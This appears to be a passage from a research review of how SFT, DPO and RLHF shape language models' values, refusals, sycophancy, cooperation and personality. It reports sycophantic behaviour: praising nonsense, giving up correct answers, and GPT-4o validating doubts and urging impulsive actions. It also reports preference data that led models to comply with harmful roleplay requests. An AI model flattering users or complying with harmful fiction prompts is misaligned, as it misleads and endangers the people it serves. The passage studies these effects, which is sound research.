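Here *h* is the activation for a prompt and reply. A large positive result means chosen replies resemble replies favouring *v* more than rejected replies do. The team ranked the values by predicted change and compared that order with the actual order. They didn't interpret the numbers individually because the value directions share a large common component that many datasets could align with. For OLMo 3's DPO step, the rank correlation was 0.741, where 1 would mean identical orders. Predictions based on 1 per cent of a dataset were similar, so the relevant signal seems to be spread through the data.

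This is a good result for such a simple method, but much of it probably comes from refusals. If the chosen replies contain fewer refusals than the rejected ones, predicting a fall in every refusal-related value would be enough to put much of the list in the right order. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* calls the wider set of results "somewhat inconclusive" and suggests that the approximations may be too simple.

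The approximation that DPO's effect depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected replies fails in two of the post's experiments. In the first, the team ran DPO on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where the chosen replies are safer than the rejected ones. The model should have become safer, but it became less safe, probably because even the chosen replies were much less safe than what OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint would have written. Training on a pair evidently also teaches a model something about what the two replies have in common.

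The second experiment used a smaller sample of OLMo 3's own preference pairs, once with the original labels and once with chosen and rejected swapped. Swapping the labels reverses the difference between the replies but doesn't change its size. Even so, training on the swapped pairs had a larger effect, making the model refuse more. The original pairs changed its values less, and less predictably. The team's explanation is that the caution SFT had taught was easier to strengthen than to undo. If agreeableness works the same way, preference data that favours warm replies could affect a warm SFT checkpoint more than equally one-sided data that favours cold replies.

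The post also gives a real example of opposing pairs partly cancelling out. DPO on only the less safe half of HH-RLHF's helpfulness pairs made the model even less safe than DPO on the full set did, despite there being fewer pairs.

### What OLMo 3's preference data rewards

Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, examined the preference data directly in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on OLMo 3's demonstrations and then ran DPO on OLMo 3's preference pairs. Using a different base model helps separate the data's influence from that of OLMo 3's pretraining.

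They analysed the replies with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each ideally standing for one recognisable concept. They grouped features that tend to appear together, and grouped preference pairs whose replies cover similar concepts. For each group of pairs, they measured how much more often a concept appeared in chosen replies than in rejected ones, then subtracted the same figure for the rest of the dataset.

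In an invented example, refusal features appear in 10 per cent of chosen replies and 40 per cent of rejected ones in a group of pairs about crime stories, a difference of −30 points. If the difference in the other pairs is −5 points, the group's score is −25. The subtraction matters because chosen replies may be longer than rejected ones, and longer replies contain more of almost every feature.

The predicted changes accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the real changes across groups of features (R² = 0.9). But the team tested this on prompts from the preference data, so the match may be weaker in other conversations. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58), partly because many of these kinds make up only about 0.1 per cent of the data.

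One strong prediction was that DPO would weaken refusals. Some prompts in the preference data present a harmful request as fiction, and the chosen reply goes along with the story while the rejected one declines. The model's overall safety score was lower after DPO than at the SFT checkpoint. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a prompt asking how a character in a thriller has illegally modified a handgun to fire automatically. The SFT model refused, while the DPO model accepted the premise and tried to help. When the team removed the suspected pairs and retrained, the model refused, which is good evidence that those pairs caused the change.

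OLMo 3 changed in the same direction. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the 7B SFT checkpoint gave harmful replies to harmful roleplay prompts 39.3 per cent of the time, and the DPO checkpoint 70.0 per cent of the time. In an article about Goodfire's work, Ai2 (2026) acknowledges that preference training improved the model's general capabilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests.

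An average value gap can mislead. OLMo 3's data may look balanced on most subjects, but in the pairs about harmful fiction, one reply helps and the other refuses, so the gap on that behaviour is nearly as large as possible.

Deference to the user changed much less. Goodfire expected DPO to make the model more sycophantic but found roughly no change overall, with an increase only in narrow contexts. For example, when users sent profound-sounding nonsense about physics, the SFT model replied neutrally and factually, while the DPO model praised them. A general sycophancy test would miss this difference, and a personality test almost certainly would too.

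Bhalla and colleagues also planted traits in the training data, including cheerfulness and conflict avoidance, which are close to extraversion and agreeableness. They rewrote the replies for 5 per cent of the demonstration prompts to show a trait. For 5 per cent of the preference prompts, they wrote new pairs in which the chosen reply showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. This was enough to produce every trait they tried. They altered both stages because they think preference training can rarely teach a behaviour that the SFT model almost never shows without damaging the model's other abilities. If so, demonstrations matter even for traits that preference training later strengthens, but the experiment doesn't test this, because they never planted a trait in the preference data alone.

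### Steering the model towards a trait

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* covers four traits that the study calls evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. To find the persona vector for a trait, the team has a model write some text that shows the trait and some that shows its opposite. It then averages the activations over each set, at one layer of the network, and subtracts:

*v* = average activation with the trait − average activation with its opposite

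To steer a model, the team adds this vector to the activations at the same layer while the model is writing:

*h* ← *h* + *c* · *μ* · *v* / |*v*|

Here *μ* is the typical size of the activations in the model being steered, and *c* sets the steering strength as a fraction of that size. This makes the strength comparable between checkpoints whose activations differ in scale.

Because base models often don't follow system prompts, the team described a character called Alex, who might intend to cause harm, and asked what Alex would do in situations such as finding a neighbour's lost wallet. A judge model scored each continuation for the trait and for coherence, and the team kept only those that passed both. Dialogues and short narratives about Alex also produced working vectors for the evil trait.

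Usable vectors for some traits appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of OLMo 3's pretraining, but others took longer. The effect of the evil vector levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while humour was still barely present when pretraining ended. Extracting a vector required a checkpoint that could already write coherent text, so the directions may have formed earlier.

The team then applied vectors from the base model to the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints. SFT reduced the effect of only the impolite vector, which fits the polite tone of most demonstrations. The effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors weakened only at DPO, and reinforcement learning then weakened them slightly more. The evil vector seemed to have a larger effect after SFT than before. All the vectors in this test came from the base model, so the team's suspicion that vectors are easier to extract from chat models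 can't explain this result.

These results measure how strongly a model responds to steering, which can change separately from its default behavior. The reported effect is the steered model's trait score minus the unsteered model's. The invented scores below, on a scale from 0 to 100, show two ways the effect of a sycophancy vector could fall from 40 to 10.

| Checkpoint | Unsteered | Steered | Effect of steering |
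|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 5 | 45 | 40 |
| After DPO, if the model resists steering | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| After DPO, if the model is more sycophantic by default | 35 | 45 | 10 |

DPO could have made the model harder to push towards sycophancy (second row), or more sycophantic to begin with, so that steering had less to add (third row). Goodfire found that overall sycophancy barely changed, which makes the second row's explanation more likely, although its experiments used a different base model. Comparing the unsteered scores at each stage would settle this for OLMo 3.

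The result for the evil vector can be consistent with the rise in harmful compliance at the same stage, because the two tests measure different behaviour. The steering test measures cruelty or manipulation in answers to neutral questions, whereas the roleplay test measures whether the model does something harmful at a user's request. The study attributes the weaker evil vector to preference data that penalises harmful content, but this explanation needs a direct check because many of OLMo 3's preference pairs reward compliance with harmful fiction.

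The team repeated the study on Apertus 8B, another open model. Base-model vectors again worked on the finished assistant, and it suppressed most traits less than the OLMo 3 assistant did. The exception was the evil trait, where vectors from most of pretraining had almost no effect. Apertus was tested only before and after all its assistant training, so the evidence that the change happens at DPO still comes from one model.

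### Cooperation in seven model families

The cooperation study by Liu and colleagues covers more models than the others, with 21 checkpoints from seven families, including OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and the beta version of Zephyr. They measured how often each checkpoint cooperated overall, as well as the effect of longer histories. Every checkpoint, including the base models, had to write a rationale and then name one of the permitted actions.

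The table shows cooperation rates when players could see the last forty rounds, averaged across the seven families and four payoff settings. The third checkpoint had further training with DPO or one of two reinforcement learning methods, so its column doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

| Game and cooperative choice | Base | SFT | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods: contribute to a shared pool | 58% | 38% | 37% |
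| Shared resource: take the smaller amount | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Donation: pay so that two others gain more | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer: pay for a benefit everyone receives | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance: join a project that needs enough members | 87% | 76% | 78% |

The average over the five games fell from 68 per cent in the base models to 41 per cent after SFT and 38 per cent after further training. Nearly nine tenths of the drop therefore happened during SFT, when the models were imitating demonstrations. The dark traits in Tulu 2 also changed mostly at this stage, but here the models became less generous.

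Part of the drop may be because the base models were guessing. In the donation game, they donated at close to the chance rate, and they did so 54.3 per cent of the time at both the most and least favourable payoff settings, which suggests that they often ignored the payoffs. The 14 per cent donation rate after SFT shows a clear preference for keeping the money.

Such a preference isn't necessarily unkind. The prompts set a high long-run payoff as the goal, and a model that has learned to follow instructions may try harder to achieve it. The trained models were also more cooperative in the Traveler's Dilemma, where each player claims a sum. Both do well if both claim a lot, but the lower claimant gets a bonus. On a scale from 0 to 100, average claims rose from 40 in the base models to 67 after SFT, then fell to 62. The safest reading is that SFT changes how models approach a game, and that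 we can't infer their generosity in a game from the considerate advice they give a user.

### Emotion concepts and habits of style

*Too Categorical to be Human* reports a result that neither SFT nor preference training changed. The team wrote 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. They asked 72 people and the models to imagine being in each scenario and feeling the named emotion, then rate the situation from 1 to 11 on 17 dimensions, such as pleasantness or effort. The models got the same wording as the people, with one dimension per prompt.

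A model's emotion concepts are sharply separated if it rates all the anger scenarios alike and very differently from the fear scenarios. Chat models separated these concepts more sharply than people did, and OLMo 3 already showed this pattern after midtraining. So a model's understanding of emotions can remain stable while its manner changes, which fits the selection account of SFT.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared models' replies on 25 measures, including length, formatting, emotional wording and stock phrases at the start and end. In two training pipelines, each model's stylistic habits appeared during SFT, and preference training then strengthened some differences between models and reduced others. The later training stages generally made the models' replies more similar in meaning.

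Qiu and colleagues also compared 18 finished models. For each measure, they scored how close two different models' replies to the same prompt were, where 0 means no closer than randomly paired replies and 1 means as close as two replies from the same model. Emotional wording scored 0.80, openings 0.12 and closings 0.10, so assistants share much of their emotional tone but begin and end their replies differently. The score for emotional wording may be somewhat inflated because the randomly paired replies answer different prompts, while replies to the same prompt can share emotional words simply because of its topic. A question about grief, for example, will draw sad words from any model.

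This gives some reason to distinguish stock polite phrases from temperament. A closing offer of further help, for example, is easy to copy from demonstrations and varies between assistants, so two assistants with the same agreeableness score could sound quite different.

### Whether politeness, harm avoidance and deference change together

The table sets out the results by stage. A dash means that the comparison covers only the step from SFT to DPO.

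| Study | Measure | Change at SFT | Change at DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Priority of safety-related values in OLMo 3 | Rises | Falls |
| *Probe-Based Data Attribution* | Harmful replies to roleplay prompts in OLMo 3 | – | Rise from 39.3% to 70.0% |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Safety score of Llama 3.1 8B trained on OLMo 3's data | – | Falls |
| Goodfire | Sycophancy after DPO, mostly on OLMo 3's data | – | About the same overall; rises in narrow contexts |
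| *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* | Response of OLMo 3 to steering | Falls for impolite only | Falls for evil and sycophantic |
| Liu and colleagues | Cooperation in five games, seven families | Falls from 68% to 41% | Falls from 41% to 38%, with DPO or reinforcement learning |
| *Too Categorical to be Human* | Separation of emotion concepts in OLMo 3 | Little change | Little change |
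| Qiu and colleagues | Differences in style between models, two pipelines | Appear | Some grow, others shrink |

Politeness, harm avoidance and deference change differently across training stages. Politeness seems to come from SFT, though the evidence is mainly one steering result and the tone of the demonstrations. Harm avoidance rises at SFT and then falls at DPO, largely because the model refuses less. Deference is harder to attribute to a stage, because DPO makes the model less responsive to a sycophantic vector, barely changes its overall sycophancy, and makes it more flattering towards some users.

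Opposite changes within agreeableness could cancel out in a single score. Suppose DPO raises a model's score on questions about compliance from 60 to 75 and lowers its score on questions about concern for others from 92 to 77. With equal numbers of questions, the average stays at 76. Changes like these might have occurred in Tulu 2, whose agreeableness score stayed flat during DPO, and Zephyr's fall might come from only one part of the trait. Lee and colleagues derived each TRAIT question from a questionnaire item, so a researcher could group the agreeableness questions by item and compare the SFT and DPO checkpoints on each group.

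## What reward from human raters adds

Tulu 2, Zephyr and OLMo 3 each had one short stage of DPO, mostly on pairs of replies that other models had written and ranked. For their early assistants, Meta and Anthropic instead paid people to compare replies, and retrained the models several times as new comparisons came in. Preference training left Tulu 2's agreeableness unchanged, but it might have a much larger effect at that scale.

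### Llama 2 Chat's five rounds

Touvron and colleagues found that tens of thousands of demonstrations were enough for good results, and that the resulting SFT model wrote about as well as the annotators. Meta therefore moved the annotators from writing replies to comparing them. Annotators can teach such a model little by writing replies, but they can still judge which of two good replies is better.

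Annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons, judging helpfulness and safety separately. Meta trained a reward model for each because a single model might struggle to learn both. Instructions for making a bomb, for example, may be helpful but are unsafe. In 18 per cent of the safety comparisons, only the preferred reply was safe. Both replies were safe in 47 per cent and both were unsafe in 35 per cent, so something other than a safe or unsafe label decided most of these choices, and tone may have been part of it.

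The reward models learned strong preferences much better than slight ones. The helpfulness model agreed with annotators 80.7 per cent of the time when they had called one reply significantly better, but only 54.7 per cent, close to chance, when they had called the difference negligible. If annotators only slightly preferred warmer replies, the reward for warmth was probably small, though a model can learn even a small bias from a million comparisons if the bias is consistent.

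Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model, at first only on its own best-scoring replies (rejection sampling) and later with PPO as well. Every week, annotators compared new replies, always from recent versions, because a reward model becomes unreliable when the chat model starts writing replies unlike those the reward model was trained on. The third version learned only from samples of the second and became worse at writing rhyming poems, so Meta added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data. A personality trait could drift unintentionally in the same way.

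Repeated rounds of training can make a model much more agreeable even if raters only slightly prefer agreeable replies. Suppose 76 per cent of a model's replies are agreeable, and agreeable replies earn a reward that is higher by 0.5*β*, where *β* is again the weight of the KL penalty. One full round of training raises the share to 84 per cent. If each round starts from the previous round's model and the rewards stay the same, the odds grow by the same factor each time, and the share reaches 97 per cent after five rounds. In practice the growth should slow, because annotators in later rounds increasingly choose between two agreeable replies, which gives them no chance to reward agreeableness.

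Llama 2 Chat's trait scores show little sign of such growth. Although its training drew on over a million human comparisons, the 7-billion-parameter version is only about as agreeable as Tulu 2, which was trained on demonstrations alone. It also scores higher on neuroticism and the dark traits. This tests the raters' influence only indirectly, because the small version learned from the 70-billion-parameter model's best-scoring replies.

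### Anthropic's pipeline without contractor demonstrations

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a pipeline in which contractors wrote no demonstrations. Anthropic started with a 52-billion-parameter model that had been through context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a certain prompt were always present. Here the prompt consisted of sample dialogues with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Bai and colleagues consider context distillation much closer to prompting than to a supervised stage. All later training was reinforcement learning, so any difference in traits between the distilled model and the finished one must be due to the reward. But the distilled model was already playing a polite character, so we can't tell from this pipeline whether reward alone would have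 created one.

The crowdworkers asked the model for help with anything they liked and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. About 20 people produced roughly 80 per cent of the data when the team first checked, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers' choices only about 63 per cent of the time. The manner this training rewarded could therefore depend heavily on the tastes of a small group.

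The comparisons came in three batches, which became the HH-RLHF dataset.

| Model that wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, usually with the best of 16 samples | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | none |

Crowdworkers preferred the final model's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57 per cent of the time. A model that only imitated the writers could at best have tied with them on average, so reward can apparently move a model further toward what raters like than demonstrations can. Bai and colleagues advise caution about this result, which may not hold for real tasks.

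*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Ethan Perez and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic's RLHF models, in some cases by having users state a view and then ask a multiple-choice question about it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perez's team found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user, and that RLHF neither strengthened nor removed this tendency. When the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's models in 2023, the base models showed little or no sycophancy, and only later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. The early evidence was therefore divided on whether assistant training caused sycophancy.

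### Whether raters prefer agreement

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users when they are wrong or would be better served by a correction. It differs from agreeableness because a kind assistant can still tell users that they are mistaken, and even a cold one can give in as soon as they object. But raters who reward agreement may also reward warmth, and sycophancy is the best-studied example of what human choices add.

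In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, in which crowdworkers chose between two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a logistic regression used these features to predict the crowdworkers' choices. It predicted 71.3 per cent of choices correctly on new pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

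Sharma and colleagues then used 266 common misconceptions to test the preference model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 assistant. The model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The model's rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers had picked each agreeing reply as the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

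Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) rated how far each reply sided with the user and judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table compares the reply people preferred with the alternative.

| Dataset | More agreeing | Equal | Less agreeing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
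| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Raters in all three datasets slightly prefer agreement, often most strongly when the user is right. The datasets differ most when the user is wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the preference for agreement was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A developer's choice of raters and instructions may therefore matter as much as any general human preference for agreement.

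Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested rewards from a model that graded replies against written criteria. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, and trained Llama 3.2 3B with criteria that either emphasised or played down each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher when the criteria emphasised the values than when they played them down. With randomly chosen values, emphasis raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. The team also cites Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training models to be warm could make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Agreeableness and sycophancy are separate traits, but rewarding agreeable qualities can also increase sycophancy somewhat.

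### When optimisation amplifies a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a reward makes a model more sycophantic. Let *A* be the average of exp(reward/*β*), the factor by which RLHF multiplies a reply's probability, over replies that agree with a user's false claim, and *C* its average over replies that correct it. If *w* is the share of agreeing replies before training, the share afterwards is:

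*wA* / (*wA* + (1 − *w*)*C*)

Sycophancy increases exactly when *A* is larger than *C*. The size of the increase also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If agreeing replies earn a reward that is higher by *β*, training raises the rate of agreement from 50 to 73 per cent in one model, but only from 2 to 5 per cent in another that rarely agreed to begin with.

Stronger training can reverse the direction of the change, because *A* and *C* depend heavily on the highest rewards. In one example, the model starts out agreeing half the time. Every correction earns a reward of 1. One in ten agreeing replies is very persuasive and earns 5, while the others earn 0. Corrections therefore earn more on average, 1 versus 0.5.

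| Strength of training | *A* | *C* | Agreeing replies afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (*β* = 10) | 1.06 | 1.11 | 49% |
| Strong (*β* = 1) | 15.74 | 2.72 | 85% |

Weak training makes this model slightly less sycophantic, but strong training makes it much more sycophantic. A short round of DPO may therefore poorly predict the effects of long RLHF, even with the same preferences. The same reasoning applies to agreeableness if a few very warm replies receive exceptionally high rewards.

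Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They wrote questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions. When the team had an SFT model write several replies and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT version.

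The results for Claude 2 are less uniform. Sharma and colleagues found that using Claude 2's preference model to choose the best of up to 32 replies reduced two kinds of sycophancy: adopting the user's wrong answer and repeating the user's mistakes. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, repeating mistakes became more common, as did adjusting feedback to the user's tastes. The two processes started from different models and used different prompts, so the preference model can't be the only influence. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier training contributed.

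Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because raters who share the misconception in the prompt will favour replies that confirm it. Both Meta and Anthropic collected their comparisons this way. The idea is still a conjecture, and separating the two roles wouldn't fully solve the problem, since the independent raters used by Sharma and colleagues also sometimes preferred the agreeing reply.

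### How much sycophancy is there after SFT

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy at each training stage in OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues against it. The second measures how often it chooses the user's stated opinion from two options. The third uses requests for personal advice to measure whether the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance and accepts the user's framing. All figures are percentages.

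| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
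| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training isn't the main cause, because every SFT checkpoint already has at least 92 per cent of the score it reaches after preference training. But much of that score was often already present in the base model, so the comparison understates the importance of the later stages. OLMo 3's score for siding with opinions rose by 21.9 points in total: 8.0 during SFT, 2.2 during DPO and 11.7 during the final reinforcement learning stage. OLMo 3's final stage included general chat. Tülu 3's final stage used tasks with checkable answers, and its score rose by only 1.5 points. Rewards for chat may explain the difference, but the two models were also trained on different data, so comparing them can't establish this.

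The personal advice test comes closest to measuring an agreeable manner. Scores on it rose by 27 to 35 points during SFT and changed by no more than 4 points during preference training. But these models' demonstrations came largely from other assistants, so some of the rise could come from raters' preferences that had shaped those assistants.

Yao and colleagues tested how 13 checkpoints, including the SFT versions of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, respond to objections on multiple-choice questions. When the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, and every later checkpoint gave in more often. In Yang and colleagues' test, by contrast, base models gave in most often. The users in that test offered increasingly elaborate arguments and citations, which might sway a base model more than a bare objection does.

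How often models change their answers also depends on how confident they were initially. Yao and colleagues measure a model's lead, the difference in log-probability between its own answer and the one the user suggests. If the suggestion reduces the lead by 2, a model with a lead of 3 keeps its answer and one with a lead of 1 changes it, although both were influenced equally. When they compared questions with similar leads, they found that base models already gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to an unreliable person's. Models therefore seem to learn to defer to claims in the prompt during pretraining, and to give in to users in conversation during assistant training.

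Preference training can still add sycophancy when no rater asks for it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO, on a different test from those Yang and colleagues used. For 125,000 of the preference pairs, Ai2 took the chosen reply from a large Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a very small one. Training on these pairs alone led to more sycophancy than training on pairs that a GPT model had judged. Training OLMo to prefer the stronger model's replies evidently also passed on some of that model's other tendencies.

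### The GPT-4o rollback

A change in reward altered GPT-4o's manner in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its ChatGPT models with SFT on ideal replies written by people or existing models, then with reinforcement learning on several reward signals. An update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April, and by 27 April it could see that the model was too eager to please. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

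In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and user ratings sometimes favoured more agreeable replies. The company had no sycophancy test in its release process. It released the model because its other evaluations looked good and users in a trial liked it, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off.

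OpenAI's update is the clearest public case of rewards changing a finished assistant's manner, and it shows that a developer has to keep maintaining a personality profile whichever training stage first produced it. It is weaker evidence about the effect of user ratings, because the update combined several changes, including some to memory, and OpenAI didn't publish separate results for each.

OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, so its new manner went beyond agreeableness in the psychological sense. On a test like TRAIT, such responses could lower its conscientiousness score and raise its neuroticism score, even while users found it more pleasant.

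### Models trained by reward without demonstrations

The opposite design removes the demonstrations and keeps the reward. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model without SFT. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required tags. OLMo 3's RL-Zero branch uses the same approach. Published personality scores for either are hard to find, although OLMo 3 RL-Zero would be easy to test because Ai2 has released its weights.

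R1-Zero's personality scores would answer only part of the question, because warm and curt correct answers earn the same reward. High agreeableness would suggest that the profile came from pretraining or is a side effect of careful reasoning. If the model scored low, that would show that rewards for correctness aren't enough to make it agreeable, but the effect of rewards from people who like warmth would still be unknown. Pretraining data may also contain chatbot conversations, so a model without an SFT stage may still have seen demonstrations.

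DeepSeek didn't treat R1-Zero as a finished assistant. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages. For its successor, R1, the company first collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, then later added more SFT and a round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. Comparing the traits of R1-Zero and R1 would therefore again fail to separate the effects of demonstrations from those of preferences.

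*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) comes somewhat closer to measuring personality. The study fed reasoning text from several models into Llama 3.1 8B and counted which personality-related features it activated. R1's reasoning activated more of these features, and more evenly, than text from DeepSeek-V3 or two Llama assistants. But R1 was also trained on demonstrations, and the variety of voices in its reasoning doesn't measure how agreeable its final advice is. The study also trained small Qwen and Llama base models on arithmetic puzzles, some with reinforcement learning alone and others with SFT on dialogues or monologues first. Running TRAIT on those models would show whether reward without demonstrations changes a base model's traits.

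To isolate what raters add, a developer would have to train two copies of one base model without demonstrations, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The developer would reward one copy only for correct answers and the other for replies that people prefer. If only the second copy became more agreeable, raters' choices would be enough to produce that agreeableness. The experiment would be expensive because a base model seldom writes a good reply for raters to choose, which is one reason developers start with demonstrations.
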